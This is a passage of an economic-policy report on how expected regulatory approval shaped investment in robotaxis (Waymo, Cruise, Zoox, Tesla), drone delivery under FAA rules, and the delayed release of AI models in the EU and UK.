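| Waymo | Ordinary cars with its driving system added | Kept the steering wheel and pedals | Sells rides in 15 metro areas; lost access to California freeways in November 2026 |
| Cruise | The Origin, a six-seat shuttle without controls | Petitioned for an exemption in 2022 | No decision by July 2024, when GM stopped the vehicle |
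| Nuro | A small delivery vehicle that carries no people | Petitioned in 2018 | Exempt from 2020, but never reached large-scale production |
| Zoox | A carriage-style taxi without controls | Certified it in 2022, then sought an exemption in 2025 | Exempt from July 2026, with paid rides from August |
| Tesla | The Cybercab, a two-seater without controls | Certified it | Rides from September 3, 2026, with an audit open since that day |

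### Waymo kept the steering wheel

NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google was partly encouraging, because the agency agreed to treat the self-driving software as the car's driver. But the letter also meant that Google could not certify its small car, which had no controls. In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, retired the small car and put its system into Chrysler minivans with ordinary controls.

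The letter may not have been the main reason. Waymo said that using mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology to more people sooner, and the small car's top speed of 25 miles an hour would have made it a poor taxi. A steering wheel also lets a safety driver take over during testing. Whatever the reason, Waymo no longer needed NHTSA to agree about steering wheels before charging for rides.

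Waymo could make this change cheaply because most of its investment in capability (software, sensors and driving data) was useful in either kind of vehicle. It postponed the purpose-built car and kept improving the driving system. By November 2025 it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Zoox, which had built its whole business around a car without controls, was still waiting for permission to charge for rides.

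### GM wrote off the Origin

General Motors, which owned Cruise, petitioned NHTSA in January 2018 for permission to deploy a version of its Chevrolet Bolt without manual controls. It later withdrew that petition in favor of a new vehicle, the Origin, which Cruise unveiled in January 2020. In 2022 GM asked to deploy up to 2,500 Origins a year, the legal maximum, according to *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel*. NHTSA still hadn't acted on the request when GM announced on July 23, 2024, that it was stopping the Origin indefinitely.

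GM equipped a production line and built dozens of Cruise Origins before it had an answer on regulatory approval, according to *4 Key Takeaways From GM's Q2, 2024 Earnings Call* (McElroy, 2024). It took a $600 million charge to write off the investment, more than the rest of Cruise's expenses for the quarter, which WardsAuto puts at $450 million.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told shareholders that Cruise would put its system in the next Chevrolet Bolt. She said this would address "the regulatory uncertainty we faced with the Origin because of its unique design" and that each vehicle would cost much less. Mathews (2024) reports in *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* that she said on the earnings call that deploying the Origin would have required "legislative change".

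If Barra was right that Congress had to act, even a prompt exemption would not have been enough, perhaps because GM could never recover the cost of the design on 2,500 vehicles a year. But GM was explaining a $600 million loss, which gave it reason to emphasize rules it didn't control, and it had another large problem.

In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman trapped underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise grounded its fleet nationwide, and GM replaced Cruise's senior managers. GM paused production of the Origin in November, according to MarkLines. NHTSA had not refused the petition, so the crash explains the pause much better than federal rules do.

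Federal rules better explain GM's choice, eight months later, of which vehicle to relaunch with. Both vehicles could use the same driving system, but only the Origin needed federal permission. The crash probably affected this choice too. Cruise had just lost its state permits, so GM could hardly expect quick federal approval for a more unusual car, and Mathews points out that a stalled car without a steering wheel is harder to move. GM also had reason to save money, since Cruise lost $1.65 billion in the first half of 2024, 28 percent more than a year earlier, according to Benzinga.

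Cruise's competitors faced the same federal standards, and Zoox kept going with a vehicle that had no manual controls. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Switching to the Bolt, which needed no federal exemption, had removed the regulatory risk but did not save the business. Doubt about approval probably hastened the end of the Origin, but the evidence that it ended Cruise is weak.

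Cruise could carry its software over to the Bolt, but little of the Origin's tooling had another use. MarketBeat (2024) reports that Cruise had resumed operations in Houston, Phoenix and Dallas. Barra presented the decision as a delay, saying the company might return to the Origin "at the right time", but the write-off implies that GM thought the option to restart was worth much less than what it had spent.

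### Two companies that got exemptions

Nuro received NHTSA's first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020, about sixteen months after it applied. The exemption allowed it to deploy up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years. Because the vehicles carried groceries and no people, it was easier to argue that they did not need mirrors or a conventional windshield. In 2021 Nuro announced a $40 million factory and test track in Nevada.

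Nuro never came near the 5,000 vehicles its exemption allowed over two years. In 2023 it cut staff and postponed large-scale production to save money, and it later began supplying its driving system for other companies' vehicles. Under the models in the earlier sections, a company without close rivals should wait for approval before committing to a factory. Nuro did have approval first, and it still could not make the vehicles profitable. The low number of exempt vehicles on the road is therefore poor evidence that the limit of 2,500 a year constrained Nuro.

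Zoox took much longer to get an exemption because it first claimed not to need one. It certified its vehicle in 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two disagreed for about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox moved into its Hayward factory in 2023, during this dispute. The investment was especially risky because the regulator already doubted that the vehicle was legal.

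Zoox may have lost little by not applying sooner, because GM's petition went unanswered in the same years. Approval became more likely in April 2025, when NHTSA opened its demonstration program to American-built vehicles. Zoox applied to the program on June 5 with its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), and NHTSA approved it that August. In return, Zoox had to "remove or cover" any statement that its vehicles met the federal standards, according to The American Bazaar, and NHTSA closed its investigation. Later that month, Zoox applied for the commercial exemption.

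The new program seems to have changed how Zoox sought approval more than what it built, since its vehicle and factory already existed. In 2024 its chief executive, Aicha Evans, argued that a vehicle needing manual controls was not a robotaxi, and Zoox had no ordinary cars in its fleet to use instead. Waymo was already selling rides, and in the factory example a company that risks losing customers to an early rival should build at lower odds of approval than one without that risk.

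Zoox was more cautious about making vehicles than about building its factory. It had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles when it received the exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The plant was making one vehicle a day when it opened in June 2025, and at that rate, counting only weekdays, it would have made nearly 300 by the time of the exemption. The fleet may have been smaller because some vehicles were elsewhere or because Zoox slowed production to change the design. But Zoox also had good reason to hold back, because vehicles built before the rule change that came with its exemption might never have been eligible for paid service.

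This matches the factory example, where a company has more reason to wait if the product is quick to build. A factory takes years to build, so Zoox had to start before it knew whether regulators would approve its cars. Once it had a factory, it could make the cars in days.

The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year has not been Zoox's main constraint so far either. Its 105 vehicles were about 4 percent of one year's allowance. The limit would matter more to a company that planned to sell hundreds of thousands of cars.

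### Tesla certified the Cybercab itself

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024 without a steering wheel or pedals. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* reports that a year later its board chair, Robyn Denholm, said Tesla would add them if the rules required it, and Tesla was soon testing Cybercabs with ordinary controls. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way* reports that Elon Musk, the chief executive, contradicted Denholm in November 2025 and said the car would have no controls, and that NHTSA confirmed the same month that Tesla had not applied for an exemption.

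By April 2026 Tesla was saying it didn't need an exemption for the Cybercab. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026), the company had designed the car to meet updated federal standards. That claim seems to conflict with the brake standard, since NHTSA did not propose dropping the foot-control requirement for automated cars until June and had not finished the change when the Cybercab went into service.

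An exemption was worth far less to Tesla than to Zoox. Axios reports that Musk's plans depend on making Cybercabs by the millions. Under an exemption, a company that wants to sell 100,000 cars a year could deploy only one in forty of them. Tesla could seek an exemption, which was likely to be approved but had a small payoff, or rely on an uncertain reading of the law with a very large one.

A rejected certification would probably not have been very expensive for Tesla at first. NHTSA estimated that its audit covered 1,000 vehicles. Tesla could perhaps have fitted them with controls, since it had already tested cars that had them. It could also have applied for an exemption, because 1,000 vehicles is below the annual limit and the July 2026 rule lets NHTSA exempt vehicles that a company has already built. Neither route would have been certain or quick. But in the factory example, a company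 that can recover 90 percent of its spending after a refusal needs a much lower probability of approval to justify investing than one that can recover nothing.

The service began on September 3 in limited parts of Austin. NHTSA recorded it as a commercial deployment with a small number of vehicles, which Tesla planned to expand gradually. However, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Tesla had not yet said when it would charge fares. It also reported that in Europe, Tesla would have needed approval for the vehicle before it carried passengers. Starting small limited what Tesla could lose in a dispute with NHTSA, but it would also make sense if Tesla was still unsure of its driving software. We can't tell from the launch which concern mattered more.

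NHTSA opened its audit the same day. Its questions, as Rivers describes them, addressed the main difficulties with Tesla's reading. NHTSA asked how the Cybercab met the requirement for a foot-operated brake, how Tesla handled mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla had, it might have broken a different rule that bars manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

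Because Tesla marked its answers confidential and NHTSA had published no conclusion by early November, outsiders couldn't judge how strong Tesla's argument was. Tesla was aiming to deliver its first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). That would make an adverse ruling harder to comply with, because a company can recall its own taxis overnight but would have to get private owners to bring their cars in.

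### How much did the signals matter?

NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google was a poor guide for investment. A company that relied on it would have been too cautious by 2020, when the agency withdrew its restriction on certification. Relying on the withdrawal could still have led to a long dispute, as it did for Zoox.

When GM made its decision in 2024, its petition was still unanswered and NHTSA's technical guidance on automated vehicles was seven years old. NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was updating that guidance for the first time since 2017. A 2022 rule had adapted the crash-protection standards to cars without manual controls, but it left the brake pedal and mirror requirements in place.

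Investors appeared to respond to the friendlier regulatory signals that began in 2025. Tesla's shares rose 4 percent after NHTSA's letter about speeding up Part 555 exemptions, and a Wccftech headline suggested that the Cybercab could have approval in months. One day's movement in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but if investors were reacting to the letter, they were right that the agency was becoming more favorable and wrong about how Tesla would respond, since it never applied for an exemption. Zoox applied and waited eleven months.

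In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that for a vehicle nobody will ever drive, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". His statement and the June proposal on brake pedals gave Tesla good reason to think the rule it might be breaking would soon be removed. On an earnings call, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, described "a great relationship" with Morrison and said the company had been open with the agency about its plans for years. Musk had contributed hundreds of millions of dollars to President Trump's campaign, but Carscoops noted that it was not known whether this had influenced the pace of the new rules.

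These signals can help explain why Tesla launched in September and gave up on adding a steering wheel. They explain the design less well, because Tesla had unveiled it before the 2024 election and Musk had ruled out controls months before the brake proposal. Musk may have expected a friendlier government all along, but he may also have wanted a car that would never need a driver.

NHTSA's audit showed that friendly remarks did not amount to permission. When NHTSA opened the audit, it said it expected to finish updating the standards "in the coming months" but that the existing ones applied until then. Its record gives companies reason to expect a longer wait. Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff also fell from a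 peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. NHTSA may move faster on rules that the administration itself wants, but a company that needs the new brake standard by a given date is taking a real risk.

The Zoox decision was a firmer signal because it set out NHTSA's legal reasoning. The agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver, and that it could not require that software to be safer when deciding on an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, told Axios that this would help Tesla certify the Cybercab, since critics had mostly attacked its camera-only driving system. But the reasoning applies only to the software, so the question about the brake pedal remains open.

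Morrison said that the equipment on Zoox's vehicle performed better than the standards required, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). The agency therefore included reporting requirements in the exemption. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that such vehicles were safe and that the government seemed to favor mass deployment.

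The lack of software standards may also be temporary. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles. A manufacturer that buys tooling now, assuming nobody will test its driving system, may face such a test before it has recovered the cost.

### California took back permission for freeways

Waymo avoided the federal question by keeping the steering wheel, but it still needs California's permission to operate there. The state grants permits in steps. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and six with permits to test without one. Only one or two currently hold a permit to deploy, which is the last step. Cruise lost both its driverless testing and deployment permits.

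In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles expanded the area where Waymo could operate. On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

By November 2026, Waymo knew its cars had a problem with construction zones. It had paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into closed sections. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and by late July the rides were returning (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

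The DMV said Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped the incidents. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101 and described the episodes as largely isolated. Both can be right, since a car that repeatedly enters a work zone can be dangerous even if it hasn't hit anyone.

Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no power. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance. Waymo may also have wanted to act before other regulators did. It had also paused freeway rides in May, so its own safety concerns could explain much of the November suspension.

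The freeway restriction stopped one kind of deployment but left the investment behind it largely usable. Waymo's cars can still earn money on city streets, and because they have steering wheels, the company still tests them on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat. The DMV wants proof that the system can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, which gives Waymo more reason to spend on that capability. As of mid-November, the DMV had not said how long its review would take.

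## How did expected approval shape investment in delivery drones?

Waymo could sell rides without a federal decision because it kept the steering wheel in its cars. Drone delivery companies in the United States have no similar way to avoid needing FAA approval. They normally have to keep a small drone in sight, which rules out most home deliveries, so they have spent more than a decade guessing when the agency would let them fly farther.

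### Dates set and dates met

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to plan for the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace by September 30, 2015, according to the text of the law published by the FAA. The next year Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, showed a delivery drone on *60 Minutes* and predicted 30-minute deliveries within four to five years. In June 2014, more than a year before the deadline, the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that the FAA would miss it, citing technical problems such as detecting other aircraft, as Vegetable Growers News (2015) reported.

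| Expected event | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe integration of civil drones (Congress) | September 30, 2015 | Missed; the FAA is still working toward it |
| Delivery by drone in 30 minutes (Bezos) | 2017 or 2018 | Amazon was flying from 11 US sites in August 2026 |
| Rule for small drones (FAA) | 2016 | Issued in 2016, for flights within sight |
| Proposed rule for routine flights beyond sight (Congress) | September 16, 2024 | Published August 7, 2025 |
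| The same proposal (executive order) | July 6, 2025 | Published a month late |
| Final rule (executive order) | February 1, 2026 | Missed |
| Final rule (Congress) | December 7, 2026 | Missed |

The FAA itself made the accurate forecast. When the 2015 date passed, a spokesperson said the rule for drones under 55 pounds would be out the following year, and it was. The FAA had already drafted the rule and was predicting when it would finish it, while Congress and the president were setting dates for work that others had yet to do. Agencies can easily miss statutory deadlines, even though statutes are hard to reverse.

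The 2024 law gave the FAA four months to propose a rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and another 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish the rule. Because the FAA published the proposal late, the final deadline moved from January to December 2026.

The White House caused some of the delay. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules, received a draft in late 2024. It had not published the draft when President Biden left office, and it sent the draft back to the FAA, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA submitted the proposal again in May 2025, a month before President Trump's order set the February 2026 date. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment, which made that date almost impossible to meet.

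DroneXL (2026) blames the delay on a dispute over which aircraft must give way. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA had sent the final rule to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, on July 10, but that its contents were not public. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still there on December 8, the day after Congress's deadline.

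The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group, said that day's deadline mattered because operators "have built their plans around it". The group wants the rule published, so it has reason to stress the harm, but a late rule does hurt any company that prepared on time. Drones and sites that were ready for February 1 would have waited more than ten months for the new rule. In the factory example, a ten-month wait after the factory is finished lowers the product's value by about 8 percent.

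### One permission at a time

The 2016 rule, Part 107, lets businesses fly small drones within the pilot's sight without getting FAA approval for each job. It made a large industry possible, and in 2025 the FAA forecast that the commercial fleet would pass one million drones by the end of the year. The FAA has amended Part 107 to allow some flights over people and at night, but a company still needs a waiver to fly out of sight under this rule.

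To get a waiver, an applicant has to show that it can fly safely, including how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers for companies, public safety organizations and individuals, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Paid delivery is harder to get into because a company that carries other people's property beyond the operator's sight for money needs a certificate under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers. The FAA (2023) told Congress that drone companies must go through the full certification process. The agency then exempts them from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement for a two-way radio on board. Companies also need permission to use the airspace, and certificate holders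 have relied on another exemption because the FAA did not yet routinely approve drone designs.

Most of these costs are the same whether a company makes a thousand deliveries or a million, which favors companies that expect to make a million and can pay for years of work beforehand. The FAA issued only five certificates to drone operators between April 2019 and January 2023. Four of the holders had taken part in an FAA trial program, which gave them an early chance to prove their methods to the agency.

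A drone company has to develop an aircraft that works and can avoid other aircraft before it can expect a decision on its application. Because applying requires much of the investment in developing the drone, the application is better evidence that the company expects approval than Hydro-Québec's was. Hydro-Québec's application cost too little to show much about its confidence.

Amazon's drone project needed regulatory expertise as well as money. *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon had to write its own standards because the FAA's usual methods assumed a human pilot, and that former employees said the company had hired too few people who understood regulation. In 2020 Amazon replaced the project's founder, Gur Kimchi, with David Carbon, a former Boeing executive who brought regulatory experience. Many of the original staff then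 left, and the project stalled while Carbon rebuilt its technical teams.

Other companies can avoid much of this by working with a certificate holder. The drone company Flytrex delivered packages in North Carolina through Causey Aviation, which held the certificate. Walmart uses Zipline and Alphabet's Wing, and DoorDash relied on partners before it got its own certificate in 2026. A partnership gives a retailer something closer to an ordinary delivery contract than an investment at risk, and the specialist takes on the risk that the FAA will refuse approval.

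### Where the companies flew first

| Company | Early flights | First US air-carrier certificate | Later scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Australia, Finland and Virginia by October 2019 | April 2019 | More than 270 sites planned with Walmart in 2027 |
| UPS | A hospital campus in Raleigh, 2019 | September 2019 | Two more areas by May 2023 |
| Amazon | England, 2016 | August 2020 | 11 US sites in August 2026 |
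| Zipline | Rwanda, 2016 | June 2022 | Four US areas in August 2026, with two more planned that year |

Amazon and Alphabet do not report their drone spending separately, and Zipline is a private company. Investors most recently valued Zipline at $7.6 billion, but that figure reflects what they expect it to earn and is a poor guide to its costs.

Two of the four companies built up much of their early experience abroad. *UAS Package Delivery Market Heating Up* (AirInsight, 2019) reports that by October 2019 Wing was delivering goods for 20 local businesses in Australia and testing deliveries to apartment buildings in Finland. Zipline began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda and had done so for more than five years before it received its American certificate. Operating abroad gave both companies paying customers and flight records while FAA approval was uncertain. They still needed that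 approval to operate in the United States, but their foreign flight records could support their applications.

UPS won the first standard certificate for drone deliveries, ahead of Amazon, but said at the time that residential deliveries were years away (Insurance Journal, 2019). Wing, by contrast, had started with a similar certificate and gone straight to people's homes. The FAA's 2023 letter lists only two UPS expansions beyond Raleigh, to Winston-Salem and to The Villages, a retirement community in Florida. Like Nuro's exemption for delivery vehicles, the UPS certificate removed a legal obstacle but did not give the company a reason to build a large fleet.

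Amazon has also pulled its drones out of Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, after testing them there. Some residents had complained about a loud buzz, though Amazon says its drones are no louder than an idling delivery truck. The FAA had let Amazon fly at both sites, so a lack of federal approval did not drive it out. Leaving probably cost little, since Amazon can move its drones to another site.

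### Expanding before the rule

On August 19, 2026, Amazon said it would expand drone delivery to nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year, six times the number it served at the time. If each new site served as many towns on average as the existing 11, Amazon would need about 55 more sites in little over four months. It did not say how many drones each site would have or how many deliveries it expected. Its drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far that year, while Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States by all methods.

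Amazon's expansion plan seems to rest mainly on approvals it already had. Each site covers about 175 square miles, a radius of about seven and a half miles, which is too far for anyone to watch a drone from the ground. According to Tolomia's *Amazon Plans Drone Delivery Expansion to 500 U.S. Cities by 2026*, the company said it holds a Part 135 certificate and waivers to fly beyond sight. Its deadline fell about three weeks after the FAA's, and earlier dates had slipped, so the company could hardly have counted on using the new rule in time.

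In a public comment on the proposed Part 108, Furchtgott-Roth argued that the rule would merely formalize flights that already happen under waivers. That is roughly right for Amazon's existing service, but a waiver system that can handle today's flights may not be able to handle a hundred times as many.

Longer-term plans depend more on the new rule. In the same week as Amazon's announcement, Uber said it was investing in Zipline, with a target of one million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029 (Sataua, 2026, *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*). Zipline makes a delivery every 20 seconds worldwide, or about 4,300 a day, so it would have to grow more than 200-fold. The companies seem unlikely to reach that target if the FAA still has to consider operations case by case. But companies can announce a target without spending anything, and Uber did not disclose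 how much it was investing.

Competition probably explains the timing better than the rule does. Walmart had completed nearly two million drone deliveries by August, up from one million in May, and was planning with Wing to reach more than 40 million Americans. DoorDash had just launched its own service. If customers settle on whichever store can deliver in half an hour, a retailer that waits for the final rule may lose them. It therefore has the same reason to build early as the factory owner with a rival.

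Expected labor rules may also have encouraged investment in drones. Herrera notes that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supports a bill that would make Amazon employ its delivery drivers directly instead of through subcontractors. Drones become more attractive if companies expect human delivery to become more expensive. The bill probably explains little of Amazon's plan, though, because only one of the five metropolitan areas the company named as next, Syracuse, is in New York.

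### What the final text could change

The August 2025 proposal would create two kinds of approval. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that lower-risk operations, such as a fleet of up to 100 delivery drones away from the most crowded areas, would need only a permit, while riskier ones would need a certificate. A small company could therefore enter the market without going through the same process as Amazon and Wing. Every operator would still need the FAA to approve the area where it planned to fly, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

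Companies that already have permission could expand more easily, but they would also lose some protection from new rivals. They also do not know how their existing waivers will carry over. AUVSI, a trade group, warned in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the proposal gave waiver holders no clear path to the new system, and it was still asking for one in December 2026. Grandfathering their operations would protect what they had spent on getting approved. If they had to apply again from the beginning, their early investment would have given them experience and customers but no lasting legal advantage.

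The dispute over right of way affects what equipment companies put on their drones. Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, which drones can pick up with a receiver, but some gliders, crop dusters and helicopters do not. Drones must currently give way to all of these aircraft. The proposal would make aircraft that do not broadcast give way to drones, except in places such as airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected and wants drones flying beyond their operators' sight to be able to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

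If the FAA keeps its proposal, an ADS-B receiver could be enough for drones in much of the country. If it adopts the rule pilots want, drones would also need cameras, microphones or ground radar. GAO found that most waivers relied on ADS-B receivers, and one drone company told it that extra sensors add weight, which makes a collision more dangerous. Amazon's drones already carry a system that watches the airspace around them, so Amazon is better prepared for a strict rule but may have paid for more than a lenient one would require. A rival that chose the lighter design is counting on the lenient version. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal, so both companies should have known that the text could still change.

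### Why drones and cars led to different spending

Drone companies could not legally make paid deliveries beyond the operator's sight without prior approval, whereas Tesla could certify its own Cybercab, start carrying passengers and answer the regulator's questions afterward. This difference affected what companies invested in before regulators decided. Zoox and GM invested in production lines for vehicles they could not yet use commercially, while drone companies had to invest in certification staff, safety evidence and test flights, or in service in another country.

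Drone delivery companies had less reason to build large fleets early, because approval took years and drones take much less time to make. A company could get its certificate first and then add aircraft as it opened sites.

The waiver system also gave the FAA evidence it would not otherwise have had. In North Texas, companies deliver packages under waivers while sharing data with the FAA and NASA on how to keep drones apart. The FAA told GAO that this work provides data it needs for the wider rule, and concluded in the proposal that companies can run much of a drone traffic system themselves. This gradual permission resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed. The companies approved first also helped supply the evidence for rules that their later rivals will have to follow.

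The rules hurt drone companies most in testing. Waymo can still test on California freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat, but a drone has no seat for a safety pilot, so a company that wants to learn from long flights over real neighborhoods needs permission for the test as well as for the service. The rules have therefore held back the technology as well as its deployment, except where companies could get a waiver or fly abroad. Amazon recently told regulators that GPS signals weaken at the low altitudes where its drones fly, and it had to ask permission to use a special radio frequency in some of its tests.

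## Did European rules delay the release of AI models?

Unlike a drone company, an AI company can develop and test a model in the United States and decide separately whether to release it in Europe, where it usually doesn't need regulatory approval first. When a model reaches Europe late, the company has usually chosen to delay it, which may or may not be because of how it expects regulators to act.

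### How often companies held models back

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has the most thorough count of delayed releases. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The share for the UK was 7 percent.

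Companies held back about 41 models from the EU and 26 from the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases in all, so it seems to count a model twice if it was held back from both. If most of the models that reached the UK late also reached the EU late, the difference is about 15 models in eight years.

Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model of the moment. Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability, the UK never waited, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could build on that model from the first day. In the factory example, a 71-day delay lowers a product's value by only about 2 percent, but the loss would be larger for a model that rivals might overtake within months.

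Meta held back the most, at about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, chiefly the GDPR, which requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images that include personal data, and the GDPR predates such models. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more trouble than text-only models.

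GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

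The comparison with the UK is useful because the UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively than UK regulators and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies were responding to more than the text of the law. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the UK also has no AI Act and developers usually support English first. It also doesn't separate the effect of stricter enforcement from the effect of uncertainty about how the law applied.

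Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had made the rules clearer. Luck could also have played a part. At the average pace of the previous eight years, the four companies would have released about 20 models in those five months. If each had an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late, none would be late about one time in ten. The companies probably released more than 20, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

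The count also leaves out some restricted models. GovAI mentions GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind, which were released only to selected organizations. A European company that was not selected had no access, but that does not count as a European delay. As companies use staged release more, a count of public launches will miss more of the models that people are waiting for.

### Working out why a model was late

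GovAI's researchers judged the most likely cause of each delay from public sources, so they depended heavily on what companies chose to say. Like GM after it stopped the Origin, a company may be too ready to blame regulators, particularly if it is also lobbying them. A company may also understate the role of regulation, because its lawyers may not want it to admit that a product might break the law.

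The best evidence comes from cases in which the regulator confirmed the delay. In 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google in the EU, that it was about to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, then said publicly that Bard would not launch that week. TRPlane reports that Google had told the commission of the planned launch only recently and had not supplied a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's data.

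The GDPR does not generally require a regulator's permission for a launch, so Google was waiting for an informal clearance that it believed it needed. Under the same law, OpenAI had already released ChatGPT in Europe without waiting, and Italy then blocked it for several weeks. Regulation only partly explains Bard's delay, because Google might have launched on time if it had sent its paperwork earlier.

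Lists of delayed products are weaker evidence than GovAI's count. A Fortune article (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape for delays to Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, Apple's AI features and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Sora was also unavailable in the UK, so the AI Act can't be the whole explanation.

### Meta's multimodal Llama

On July 18, 2024, Meta said it would release a multimodal version of its Llama model, which handles images, audio or video as well as text, in the coming months, but not in the EU. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) reported that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta said the difficulty was how to comply with the GDPR, and complained that European authorities would not let it train on public data, which it said Google and OpenAI had done.

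Outsiders had trouble telling which law was responsible. Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU* first considered the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts the largest platforms, and then suggested the AI Act. The article also reported that Meta would still bring text-only models to the EU. This fits Meta's explanation fairly well, since GovAI found that other kinds of model met more obstacles than text-only models.

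Meta may also have wanted to put pressure on officials. Llama was free to download, so Meta lost few sales by holding it back, and much of the harm fell on European developers. Meta announced the decision months before the release, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted time to settle a legal point. The announcement came as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was setting out plans for a new five-year term that included tougher enforcement of technology rules.

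If a year's delay costs a company a tenth of a product's European value, waiting is profitable when it improves the terms by more than about 11 percent. This is true whether the terms improve because regulators explain the law or because they make concessions. The company can also hold out more easily than the owner of the single-purpose factory, who has nowhere else to sell. Meta could release the model outside Europe in the meantime.

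When Meta released the models that September, it did not license the multimodal ones to people or companies based in the EU, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with them. Euronews (2024) reported that Meta again cited the GDPR. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar exclusion. Meanwhile, Meta brought a text-only assistant to Europe in March 2025, and in May it began training on the public posts of its European users.

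Meta eventually got the training data it had complained about, but withholding Llama may have done little to bring that about. The EU's data protection regulators had issued a joint opinion in December 2024 on when developers may use personal data. Meta could reasonably have waited for that opinion, and it could also have hoped to influence it. Because Meta was in a dispute over data at the time, the evidence that it withheld Llama over a legal obstacle is stronger than the evidence that it did so as a bargaining move, but both could be true.

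### Apple's delay came from a different law

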